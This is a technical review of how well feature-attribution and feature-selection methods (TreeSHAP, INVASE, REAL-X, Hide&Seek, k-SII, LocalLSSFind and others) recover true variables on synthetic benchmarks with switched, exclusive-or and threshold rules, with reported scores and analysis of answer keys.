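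The drawback is that the predictor must work with every possible list, and the number of lists doubles with each added variable. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that REAL-X predicts less well because the short lists it selects differ from most of the random lists it trained on. In their tests, it scored 98 / 15, 88 / 9 and 91 / 4 (TPR / FDR) on the three switched sets, so it found the switch but listed more irrelevant variables than INVASE on Syn4 and Syn5. Oosterhuis and colleagues measured a higher FDR on Syn4, at 42%.

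Training the predictor separately doesn't guarantee that the switch stays on the list either. In Puli and colleagues' example, a separately trained predictor gives the correct label an average log-probability of −0.44 from the active variable alone and −0.69 from the switch, $c$, alone. A list limited to one variable should therefore still leave out the switch. Listing both raises the score to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12. With a penalty between 0.12 and 0.25 per variable, REAL-X would do best by listing only the active variable.

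Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage only if the probability of choosing a list depends solely on the values on that list. Dropping $x_{11}$ because it is negative breaks this condition. They tested four selectors, including REAL-X, on a problem small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for each list length. All four exceeded that limit, so they must have leaked. REAL-X's selector still takes the whole row as input, and it can choose variables whose values happen to push the predictor towards the right answer.

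Their own method, SUWR, picks variables in steps. Each choice depends only on the values already picked, and picks can't be undone, which rules out leakage. The drawback is that the first pick can't depend on the row, but this suits a switched rule, where the same variable should come first every time. SUWR learned to start with $x_{11}$ and selected it in every row, with a TPR of 98% and an FDR of 20% on Syn4.

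### Filling the gaps with random draws

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but changes what the predictor sees in place of a missing variable. Its selector gives each variable a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_jx_j + (1-m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a value of the same variable from a randomly chosen training row. Because $m_j$ can change smoothly, both networks can train together by ordinary means, and a run takes about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

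Suppose Hide&Seek's selector drops $x_{11}$ completely whenever it is negative. Half of the replacement values are positive, so in a quarter of all rows the predictor receives a positive value even though the product rule applies. It can't distinguish these rows from the ones where $x_{11}$ is actually positive, so its predictions are less accurate.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the selector keeps or replaces each variable completely and the replacements fit the values it kept. The predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as the original data. But this holds only if the choice of which variables to keep doesn't depend on the values being replaced. In the example above, 75% of the numbers in slot 11 would be positive instead of 50%, and a negative number would still reveal that $x_{11}$ was negative. Random draws penalize the selector for omitting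 the variable, but the omission can still reveal information about its value.

Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently of the other variables, so when inputs are correlated, the predictor might learn to recognise unlikely combinations. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, as Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of rows at every correlation up to 0.9.

The method needs a carefully timed penalty. Ellinson and colleagues raise it with the square of the training time, so that the networks learn to predict before they learn to select fewer variables. When they raised it linearly, the average TPR over the six datasets fell from 98% to 78%. Irrelevant inputs also hurt performance. With 100 variables, Hide&Seek's F1 on Syn6 was 70%, slightly below TreeSHAP's 72%.

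### Results on credit-card data

Ellinson and colleagues compared three of the selectors on their credit-card variant of the six datasets, which has 30,000 customers and uses age as the switch. The table shows the median TPR / FDR in percent over 20 runs.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 1 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 87 / 34 | 96 / 28 | 87 / 39 |
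| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 58 / 31 | 80 / 28 | 73 / 31 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 22 | 49 / 13 | 63 / 11 | 63 / 35 | 79 / 41 | 48 / 38 |

Hide&Seek found the most true variables on all three switched sets, but about a third of its picks were wrong, compared with 3% to 4% on independent inputs. REAL-X did no better than INVASE on Syn5 and much worse on Syn6, so separate training alone did not make it the better method here.

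Leakage alone can't explain INVASE's lower scores. If INVASE had left only age out of every list, its TPR would still have been at least 67% on Syn4 and 80% on Syn6, so it must also have missed variables in the active branch.

Correlations between the columns probably cause many of these errors. In Syn2, for example, the four true variables appear to be the same customer's bills from four consecutive months. If three nearly determine the fourth, a selector can omit the fourth with little loss of accuracy, but that counts as a miss under the answer key. INVASE nevertheless found all four, while Hide&Seek found two thirds of them and REAL-X about half.

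## Exclusive-or, ring and threshold targets among irrelevant variables

On switched rules, many of TreeSHAP's mistakes involve selecting variables from the inactive branch. Another kind of test rules out this mistake by using the same true variables in every row. The difficulty comes from hiding them among many irrelevant variables, or decoys. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues compared about 20 methods on such data in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), and published a revised version in 2024 as *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*.

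### Two to six variables among 2,048

Each dataset has 1,000 rows, half of them positive. In four of the datasets, all variables are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | A row is positive if | True variables |
|---|---|---|
| RING | the point $(x_1, x_2)$ lies in a ring around the centre of the square | 2 |
| XOR | exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is above 0.5 | 2 |
| RING+XOR | $x_1, x_2$ satisfy a ring rule or $x_3, x_4$ satisfy an exclusive-or rule | 4 |
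| RING+XOR+SUM | either of those rules holds, or $x_5+x_6$ plus noise is at least 1.41 | 6 |

In the fifth dataset, DAG, seven variables cause the label and many others correlate with it only because they share a cause.

The smallest version of each of the first four datasets contains only the true variables. Larger versions add decoys, up to 2,048 variables in total. Each method ranks all the variables, and its score is the share of the $p$ true variables that appear in its top $p$. For methods that score each row separately, such as saliency maps, Passemiers and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over rows to get one ranking.

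The table shows scores in percent, averaged over all versions of each dataset. Every method gets 100% on the version without decoys, so even a random ranking averages 18% to 25%. The last row is calculated from the scoring rule.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG (7 causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40 | 82 | 78 | 29 |
| Random forest importance | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 | 21 |
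| mRMR | 100 | 11 | 82 | 75 | 17 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 | 14 |
| Saliency maps | 32 | 58 | 35 | 54 | 14 |
| Shapley values of a neural network | 33 | 55 | 33 | 53 | 14 |
| FSNet | 20 | 18 | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

Random forest importance adds up how much the splits on a variable reduce the mix of labels, and TreeSHAP explains the same forests of 500 trees. mRMR selects variables without a model, choosing ones that are each informative about the label but don't repeat each other. LassoNet and FSNet are neural networks that learn which inputs to keep. Saliency maps use the slope of an ordinary network's output with respect to each input.

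TreeSHAP and the forest found both ring variables every time, even among 2,046 decoys. TreeSHAP did worse than most of the neural methods on exclusive-or. LassoNet found both exclusive-or variables every time with up to 512 variables but, judging by its average, found neither in the two larger versions.

The neural networks failed elsewhere mainly because they memorised the training data. With 64 random variables, an ordinary network could fit 1,000 labels that had nothing to do with them. A 12-hour search for better settings on each dataset didn't help much when there were many decoys, and the AUROC for predicting the label was only 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR. Some neural scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Between the two versions of the paper, the XOR score of DeepPINK, another neural method, rose from 17% to 34%, while FSNet's fell from 31% to 18%. The forest and TreeSHAP scores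 stayed the same.

### Why greedy trees miss exclusive-or

Passemiers and colleagues point out that a tree needs only three splits to represent XOR perfectly, one on $x_1$ at 0.5 and then one on $x_2$ at 0.5 in each branch. The first split is hard to find because, as with fever and cough, a split on either variable alone looks no better than a split on a decoy.

The ring is different because each of its variables is informative by itself, so a greedy search can use them immediately. The formula gives 46% positive rows when $x_1$ is at the centre, 80% when it is 0.235 away, and none when it is more than 0.465 away.

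On XOR, a tree has to split on $x_1$ or $x_2$ by luck before the other becomes useful. If every variable is equally likely to be chosen for a split, five successive splits have a 15% chance of including at least one of the two among 64 variables, and a 0.5% chance among 2,048.

Five even splits reduce the tree's 1,000 rows to about 30 per node, and with so few rows some decoys look useful by chance. If 15 of the 30 rows are positive and each decoy is split at its median, the best of 2,046 decoys will typically classify 24 rows correctly, and the true partner has to compete with it for the next split.

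The advantage of the partner variable, $x_2$, also depends on where the tree happened to split $x_1$. If that split was at 0.25 instead of 0.5, splitting $x_2$ at 0.5 classifies every row correctly on the smaller side but only two thirds of the rows on the larger side.

Passemiers and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the learning algorithm, not from trees as a type of model, and that looking one split ahead would solve it. More data also helps, as it did for TreeSHAP on Syn1, because trees can make more splits before they run out of rows and decoys are less likely to look useful by chance.

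The exclusive-or rule is easier with coin-flip variables. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* used an exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, mixed in with irrelevant coin flips, and only about 400 training rows.

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) reports that random forests and XGBoost typically ranked the two true variables on top in that test. A binary variable has only one possible threshold, so if a tree splits on $x_1$ by chance, the split is always in the right place, and a split on $x_2$ then separates the labels completely.

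The combined datasets are also easier than they look. In RING+XOR, a row satisfies the exclusive-or rule only if the product of the distances of $x_3$ and $x_4$ from 0.5 is at least 0.0337, a minimum set to keep the labels balanced. A row whose $x_3$ is within 0.067 of the centre therefore never satisfies the rule, while a row with $x_3$ at the edge satisfies it 43% of the time, so $x_3$ is informative by itself. The mRMR scores support this explanation. The method did worse than chance on XOR but scored 82% on RING+XOR, so it must have found at least 63% of the exclusive-or variables there. TreeSHAP's 82% on the same data is therefore weak evidence that it can find variables that are informative only as a pair.

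### When an exclusive-or is unbalanced

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested exclusive-or with two variables and no irrelevant ones, so the methods didn't have to pick out the relevant variables. Their ground truth gives each variable half the credit. They found that the SHAP methods always gave one variable more credit than the other, and that SHAP scores were further from the ground truth than those of the other methods.

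The answer key may be the problem here. The two variables are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1, and the second is positive in 84% of rows. If the rule compares both with zero, the sign of the first variable alone predicts the label 84% of the time. This would explain why a greedy tree of depth two reached 100% accuracy. It would also give the variables 46% and 54% of the tree's importance, close to the 44% and 56% that Ayad and colleagues report.

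Under that rule, exact Shapley values also differ, with the first variable getting 73% of the total absolute score on average and the second 27%. A correct calculation should therefore favour one variable. Another weakness of the averages is that a third of the exclusive-or datasets had half their labels flipped at random, which leaves nothing to learn.

### A model that represents pairs directly

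A model that doesn't grow by greedy splits can avoid the first-split problem. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process, which predicts a new row's target from its similarity to the training rows. They build theirs as a sum of separate functions for every variable, pair and larger group. To get a variable's Shapley value, they divide each function's value equally among its variables and add up the shares:

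$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|}.$$

For a product of centred, independent variables, this gives the same equal split as before.

The tests used three synthetic datasets with 20 variables and 1,000 rows, and scored each method by the average rank it gave the influential variables. The proposed method ranked these variables better than LIME and several sampling-based SHAP methods. A version that produces one ranking for the whole dataset also beat a tree ensemble and other variable selectors, particularly on the data with the most complex interactions.

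The first-order Sobol index did poorly in that comparison. It measures how much of the output's variance each variable explains alone, which is zero for both variables in a balanced exclusive-or. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test TreeSHAP, and searching 20 variables is much easier than searching 2,048, so we can't tell from their results how TreeSHAP would do on the hardest versions of exclusive-or.

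### Why a fixed answer key suits TreeSHAP

When the true variables are the same in every row, exact Shapley values of the true function give every decoy a score of zero, so a decoy's high rank must come from the fitted model or the computation. Under a switched rule, where the true variables change from row to row, variables that are inactive in a row get credit there even if the model is perfect.

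Averaging over rows also helps, because a decoy can easily get a high score in one row by accident but is less likely to do so across the whole dataset. But on Syn4, averaging would remove the differences between rows that the test is about, since no single list of five variables can exceed a TPR of 80%.

The key for RING+XOR is also lenient. If a row satisfies only the ring rule, it is positive because of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the key counts $x_3$ and $x_4$ as well. A stricter key would count only the variables in the rules that the row satisfies.

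### Threshold rules that hold in some rows

Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, use that stricter kind of key. Their data follow the locally spiky sparse model, in which the expected target is a sum of threshold rules:

$$\text{expected target}=b+\sum_{r} c_r\,h_r(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $h_r(x)$ is 1 if the row meets all the conditions of rule $r$ and 0 otherwise. A rule that holds changes the expected target by $c_r$. Each condition requires one variable to be below or above a threshold, and the direction is fixed in advance. A signed variable is a variable together with its direction, such as "$x_1$ is low". For a rule with several variables, the key lists the interaction only in rows where the rule holds.

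Exact Shapley values don't match this key. In one simulation, the target is the number of rules that hold, plus noise. One rule requires $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be below 0.707, and the other requires the same of $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each rule holds in half of the rows. In some rows, the first rule holds but the second fails because $x_3$ is too high.

| Variable | Condition met? | Exact Shapley value | In the key? |
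|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| $x_2$ | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| $x_3$ | no | −0.60 | no |
| $x_4$ | yes | 0.10 | no |

The top-ranked variable, $x_3$, belongs to the rule that doesn't hold. Its score is large because it alone keeps the row from gaining another point. The same disagreement occurs on switched rules, but here there is no switch variable.

### Reading interactions from tree paths

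Instead of explaining the forest's output, Vuk and colleagues look at which splits occur together. Their method, LocalLSSFind, works as follows.

1. It trains a random forest and ignores splits that barely improve the fit.
2. On each path from the root to a leaf, it records every variable the first time it appears, with the direction the path takes.
3. It calculates how often a set of signed variables appears on a random path that goes left or right with equal probability at each split. It multiplies this by 2 for each variable in the set, to offset the chance of taking a wrong turn.
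4. It keeps the smallest sets whose adjusted frequency is close to 1.
5. Of those, it reports the sets that also appear on the explained row's own path in nearly all trees.

Suppose the only rule is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ must both be low. A random path takes the low side of both splits a quarter of the time, so the adjusted frequency is 1. If $x_1$ is high, the rule has failed and splitting on $x_2$ no longer helps. The set "$x_1$ high, $x_2$ low" can therefore appear only in trees that split on $x_2$ first. If half the trees do, its adjusted frequency is 0.5, and the method drops it.

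Vuk and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, LocalLSSFind reports exactly the interactions in the key up to a chosen size. The proof requires independent, uniform variables and suitably small cut-offs.

### How TreeSHAP's interaction scores ranked

They compared LocalLSSFind with TreeSHAP on data with 20 variables and one or two rules, at four noise levels. They ranked sets of variables by the product of LocalLSSFind's two frequencies or by TreeSHAP's interaction scores. The table shows the percentage of rows for which the top ten sets included every active interaction. Ranges cover the four noise levels.

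| Rules | Variables per rule | TreeSHAP, 1,000 rows | TreeSHAP, 10,000 rows | LocalLSSFind, 1,000 rows | LocalLSSFind, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.1–0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 1–15 | 3–21 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0–0.02 | 0 | 99.9–100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0–0.04 | 0–0.01 | 99.6–99.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03–0.3 | 0.1–1.3 | 39–91 | 99–99.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7–26 | 59–79 |

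LocalLSSFind had to identify both the variables and their directions, while TreeSHAP had to identify only the variables. LocalLSSFind had difficulty only with two larger rules, where a path must be long to contain a whole rule and few training rows reach its end.

TreeSHAP's very low scores need an explanation. Ten random picks from the 1,350 possible sets of up to three variables would include a given pair 0.7% of the time, and with one pair, TreeSHAP did about that well or worse. But LocalLSSFind recovered the pairs from the tree paths, so the forests had learned them.

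The Shapley definition can't fully explain this result either. With one or two active pairs, exact interaction scores would be zero for any set containing a decoy, so every active pair would fit in the top ten. Noise in the forest also doesn't easily explain why TreeSHAP did better on rules with three variables than on pairs, which are easier to learn. The way the interaction scores were calculated or ranked may be partly responsible. The test shows that this procedure failed to find active interactions, but it is little evidence of how well TreeSHAP's ordinary scores find single variables.

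LocalLSSFind's success also depends on the type of rule. In these simulations, each variable affects the average target on its own. With one pair, the average target is 0.71 when $x_1$ is low and 0 when it is high, so a greedy tree can find the first split. The proof also requires that no two rules share a variable. Exclusive-or violates this condition because it needs one rule for "$x_1$ high, $x_2$ low" and another for the reverse. A switched rule also violates it because the switch variable appears in both branches.

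## Explaining a known function instead of a fitted model

The recovery scores reported so far combine errors from the attribution method with errors from the model, which may not have learned the formula. Some researchers avoid this by skipping training and applying the method to the formula itself, or to a neural network whose weights they set by hand. Any mismatch must then come from the attribution method or the answer key.

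### The same test with and without training

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) runs every test at both levels. The methods explain first the true function, then a random forest, an XGBoost model and a small neural network, each trained on 3,000 rows from that function with a little noise added. Each row has eight variables, all uniform between 0 and 1, and independent in every scenario except the last.

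| Scenario | Target | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a weighted sum of $x_1$ to $x_4$ | none |
| Pair | $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$ | 1 |
| Suppressor | $2x_1-5x_1x_2+x_3$ | 1 |
| Two pairs | $3x_1x_2-3x_3x_4+x_5$ | 2 |
| Exclusive-or | exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus $0.5x_3$ | 1 |
| Three-way | $10x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 |
| Conditional | $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5>0.5$, otherwise $x_1$ | 3 |
| Correlated | as Pair, with $x_1$ and $x_3$ strongly correlated | 1 |

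In this test, the methods score pairs of variables instead of single variables. k-SII extends the Shapley value to groups of up to $k$ variables, with $k=2$ here. Its score for a pair is the sum of the pair's two SHAP interaction values. This sum is the average, over all groups of the other variables, of what the pair adds beyond its members' separate contributions. Oh's own method, localized CBFI (case-based feature importance), calculates this extra contribution once, with all the other variables held at the row's values.

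Eight variables form 28 pairs. For each row, Oh ranked the pairs by absolute score and measured precision@k, the share of the top $k$ pairs that truly interact. Here, $k$ is now the number of true pairs. The table shows precision@k in percent, averaged over the seven scenarios with interactions, with five random seeds and 20 test rows each.

| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
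|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 100 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| TreeSHAP interaction values | – | 91 | 91 | – |
| Localized CBFI | 99.8 | 89 | 91 | 86 |

k-SII therefore lost 5 to 6 percentage points from training, and CBFI lost 9 to 14. Both methods explained the same models, so the models alone can't account for all of CBFI's loss. Oh attributes the difference mainly to sampling noise in CBFI, which used 200 background rows. That noise did little harm on the true function, where a pair that doesn't interact scores exactly zero for every background row. Training can't explain TreeSHAP's 3-point gap to k-SII either. The two methods may have used different value functions, but Oh doesn't say which version of TreeSHAP the test used.

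In the additive scenario, training introduced false interactions. No pair interacts in the formula, and k-SII gave every pair a score of zero when it explained the formula directly. When it explained the fitted models, its largest false score was about 4% of the output's standard deviation for the two tree models and 1% for the neural network. Trees approximate a smooth sum with steps, which creates small interactions that the formula doesn't have.

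Small false scores matter because true scores can be small too. In the pair scenario, the true interaction is $5(x_3-0.5)(x_4-0.5)$, which is zero when either variable is at its mean. It is below 3% of the target's standard deviation in about 13% of rows, so a false pair can easily outrank it there. The exclusive-or interaction, however, is 0.5 or −0.5 in every row, almost a full standard deviation, so the pair is easy to find once the model has learned it.

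When Oh averaged the scores over the test rows, all three methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario and for every model. With only eight variables and 3,000 rows, the trees evidently learned even exclusive-or. The 5 to 6 points that k-SII lost therefore came from training on an easy problem, and it could lose far more if a model learned the rule poorly.

In a harder test, Oh placed five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 variables and counted how many appeared in each method's top five. TreeSHAP found 74% to 84% of them. Its near-zero scores in Vuk and colleagues' random-forest study therefore seem more likely to come from that study's procedure than from a general weakness in the method.

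### A switched rule with a more lenient key

On the true function, k-SII also scored perfectly on the conditional scenario, where $x_5$ switches the rule. This result is consistent with the finding that exact Shapley values credit inactive variables, though the two seem to conflict, because the answer key is different.

No false pair in Oh's results scored above zero on the true function, so the key must include all three pairs among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$ in every row. When $x_5$ is below 0.5, however, the target equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. The k-SII score for the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ is still a quarter of the product's full interaction, the same share that inactive variables got in the earlier derivation. This pair is correct under Oh's key but would be a false discovery under a key like that of Syn4.

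CBFI gives that pair exactly zero in those rows because it holds $x_5$ at its actual value. Zero is correct, since the pair is inactive there, but it ties the pair with all the false ones. By calculation, these ties should lower CBFI's average AUROC for ranking true pairs above false ones to 0.988, close to the 0.990 that Oh reports.

### What pair scores add to single scores

Oh's paper didn't measure how well single-variable scores recover the true variables, but we can calculate those scores on the true function. In the exclusive-or scenario, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get a Shapley value of 0.25 or −0.25, while $x_3$ never gets more than 0.25 in absolute value. The single-variable scores already identify the two variables, and the pair score adds only that they interact.

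On a switched rule, single-variable scores can rank an inactive variable first, and pair scores don't fix this. In the earlier Syn4 row, $x_{11}$ is negative, the product $x_1x_2$ is 0.6 and the inactive variable $x_3$ is 2. The k-SII score is 0.45 for the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, but −1.5 for the pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$. The top pair by absolute value therefore includes $x_3$, which has no effect on the row.

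CBFI also calculates two effects for each individual variable. The standalone effect is the average change when that variable takes the row's value and the rest come from a background row. The in-context effect is the average change when the variable goes from a background value to the row's value while the rest of the row stays fixed. Oh compares the two effects to label how the variable acts. The definitions give these results for the same Syn4 row.

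| Variable | Shapley value | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.25 each | 0 | 0.6 each | amplified |
| $x_3$ | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | gated |
| $x_4$ to $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | inactive |
| $x_{11}$ | −0.65 | 0 | −1.2 | amplified |

"Amplified" means that the other values in the row strengthen the variable's effect, and "gated" means that they switch it off. The in-context effect is non-zero for exactly the three variables in the answer key, because the key comes from the same experiment of holding some variables fixed and redrawing others. If a model learned Syn4 perfectly, ranking variables by in-context effect would find the true ones in almost every row.

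The in-context effect fails when either of two symptoms is enough for a high score, because it gives both symptoms zero for a patient who has both. Oh labels such variables "redundant". To distinguish this case from gating, the method checks whether the other variables alone reproduce at least half of the lost effect. This check can mislabel variables. If the product in the Syn4 row were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the check would label $x_3$ "redundant", although the product doesn't usefully replace $x_3$.

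Pair scores can't separate the two cases. Suppose each symptom occurs in half of the patients, and drop the factor of ½ from the earlier interaction formula. Under "either is enough", a patient with both symptoms has an interaction of $1-1-1+0.75=-0.25$. Under "both needed", a patient with only the first has $0-0.5-0+0.25=-0.25$. The score is the same even though the first patient has a spare symptom and the second lacks a necessary one.

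Oh tested the labels on fitted models, taking the correct label from the formula. CBFI was right in 86% to 88% of cases. Labels based on the sign and size of k-SII scores were right in about 50% of cases, and never for gated or redundant variables. When Oh applied the CBFI rules to k-SII scores and included the total attribution of the other variables, accuracy reached 88% to 91% with the better version of the rule. The Shapley scores together therefore contain the necessary information, but the pair score alone does not.

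The difference also appears on real data. In random forests trained on four public datasets, Oh compared variables whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. In 45% to 57% of these comparisons, the variables had different labels. This measures how much the labels add to a SHAP value. It can't show whether the labels are right, because nobody knows the correct labels for those data.

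### Two thousand generated formulas

An earlier test covered far more functions. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas and applied five explanation methods directly to them. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 variables, some of them unused, and interactions of up to three variables. Each formula was a sum of terms, so the contribution of every term was known exactly.

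A term such as $x_1x_2$ has one contribution, but LIME and SHAP give separate scores to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the scores of variables that share a term and compare the total with that term's contribution. They merge terms that share a variable into one group. The test checks the total for each group but not how a method divides it. If the product contributes 1, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 count the same as 1 and 0. On Syn4, all seven variables would form a single group, and any method whose scores added up to the prediction would pass.

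Kernel SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but all five methods got worse as the formulas had more variables, more interactions or interactions among more variables. SHAP's errors must come from the calculation, which sampled groups of variables and reduced the background data to 100 representative points. Exact Shapley values would have matched the true contributions, because for a sum they always give each group its own contribution minus that contribution's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing.

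The methods explained different sets of formulas. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%, partly because LIME's altered rows could fall outside the range where a formula was defined. LIME seemed to improve as the number of variables grew, because the large formulas it could explain were the simpler ones. SHAP's lead over LIME is more convincing because SHAP was also scored on formulas that LIME couldn't explain.

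Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the comparison with models trained on real data. They fixed each model's structure in advance as a sum of known terms, so each term's contribution could be read off after training. They measured error by cosine distance, where 0 means that two sets of contributions are proportional. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. These scores compare the explanations with the fitted model, so they don't depend on whether the model had learned the right terms.

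### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set a neural network's weights by hand so that the network computes a chosen rule exactly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on data from the same rule. In their interaction test, a variable $c$, either 0 or 1, determines which of two weights applies to a continuous variable $x$.

Suppose the weight is 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$. For a row with $x=2$ and $c=1$, the network predicts 6. Setting $x$ to zero first lowers the prediction to 0, and then setting $c$ to zero changes nothing, so the answer key assigns 6 to $x$ and 0 to the switch $c$. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $c$, because they average over both orders. This answer key never assigns the switch any credit, whereas the Syn4 key counts the switch as a true variable in every row.

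The table shows the mean squared error against this key, averaged over five runs. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity at a reference input. Shapley sampling estimates the same values as Kernel SHAP.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
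| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME (without regularisation) | 0.099 | 0.104 |

Shapley sampling had almost the same error on both networks, which suggests that most of its error comes from the difference between the Shapley definition and the key. Kernel SHAP's extra error is probably sampling noise. The standard deviations across runs were nearly as large as the average errors, so the ranking of methods on the trained network means little.

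A hand-built model removes learning error, but an attribution method's score can still depend on how the model was built. The perfect score of Integrated Gradients is an example. The method follows a straight line from the all-zero reference to the row, passing through values such as $c=0.4$ that never occur in the data. Its attributions match the key only if the network uses the second weight along nearly the whole line. The network's designers chose how it behaves there, and training on values of 0 and 1 would not determine that behavior.

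In another test, one variable cancels the effect of another. If a variable worth 6 points is cancelled, the key assigns 6 to it and −6 to the cancelling variable. Exact Shapley values would be 3 and −3, yet Shapley sampling had the lowest error on the hand-built network, at 0.055. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each had an error of 0.175. Lee and colleagues think this is because the cancellation makes the network's slopes zero, so neither variable gets credit.

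### Taking the reference from the fitted model

A third approach keeps the trained model but calculates the correct answer from the model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for a network with three inputs between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2}>0.6.$$

They lowered one input at a time by 0.01 and recorded how much the network's output changed. This needs no reference point, and every altered row is valid. They measured how much each method's scores overlapped with these changes, where 1 is a perfect match. The network's gradient (its slope for each input) scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

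The gradient does well almost by definition, because the key measures the effect of a very small step, which is nearly the same as the slope. Other methods measure something else, as the sum in the formula shows for one row.

| Variable | Value | Share of the sum, compared with zero | Share of the effect of a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 71% | 20% |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 16% | 57% |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 13% | 23% |

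Most of the sum comes from $x_1$, but the sine of $x_1$ is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in $x_2$ matters more. Both columns are correct, yet they overlap by only 49%, so Kernel SHAP's 0.60 is weak evidence of a fault. The formula has no product or switch, so its only interactions come from the threshold.

Researchers can avoid this mismatch by comparing estimated Shapley values with exact ones. The practice goes back at least to *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the XAI-Bench library. The library draws its data from known distributions, so it can calculate how the remaining variables are distributed given the values of any group of variables. It then computes the conditional Shapley values of a trained model and correlates each attribution method's scores with them. Exact calculation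 limits the number of variables, and the main experiments used only five.

For a neural network trained on an additive target, with a correlation of 0.5 between the variables, SHAP's scores correlated with the exact values at 0.81 and LIME's at 0.71. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates the dependence between variables, reached 0.93. It had the advantage here because the reference values were conditional. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test, where the variables were independent, SHAPR did much worse than ordinary SHAP.

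A perfect match with such a reference shows only that a method calculates Shapley values accurately, because exact Shapley values can still rank an inactive variable first.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the data

A method that explains a trained model more faithfully also reports the model's mistakes more accurately. The small interactions that k-SII found in the additive scenario were probably real features of the trees, even though the formula has no interactions.

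Larger mistakes can occur when variables are nearly identical. Oh tested models on data in which $x_2$ was almost a copy of $x_1$. XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and CBFI labelled $x_2$ inactive in 72% of rows. If $x_2$ had produced the target and $x_1$ were the copy, a model that used only $x_1$ would predict almost as well as one that used $x_2$. A perfectly faithful method would then name $x_1$ and leave out $x_2$, and a test against the model's own behaviour would count that answer as correct.

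## Whether an accurate model gives accurate attributions

With real data, people usually judge whether a model has learned the right pattern by how well it predicts new rows. A model that relies on a copy of the true variable can also predict well, so accuracy can't prove that the attributions identify the right variables. It is still some evidence that they do, and researchers can use synthetic data to measure how strong that evidence is.

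### The best accuracy the noise allows

Because the labels in Syn1 to Syn6 are partly random, even someone who knows the formula can only predict the more likely label, and will be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|U|}}.$$

Averaging the probability of the more likely label over the data gives the highest expected accuracy that any model can reach. Numerical integration puts this at about 63% for Syn1, 82% for Syn2 and 73% for Syn4, where half the data follows the Syn1 rule and half follows the Syn2 rule. The best possible AUROC on Syn1 is about 0.70.

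A model with 62% accuracy has therefore learned nearly everything it can in Syn1, but has missed a lot in Syn2. With a million training rows, TreeSHAP recovered 98% of the true variables in Syn1 from a model that could be expected to get only 63% of the labels right. The labels in the exclusive-or data of Passemiers and colleagues have no noise, so the neural networks' AUROC of 0.58 reflects a failure to learn the target well.

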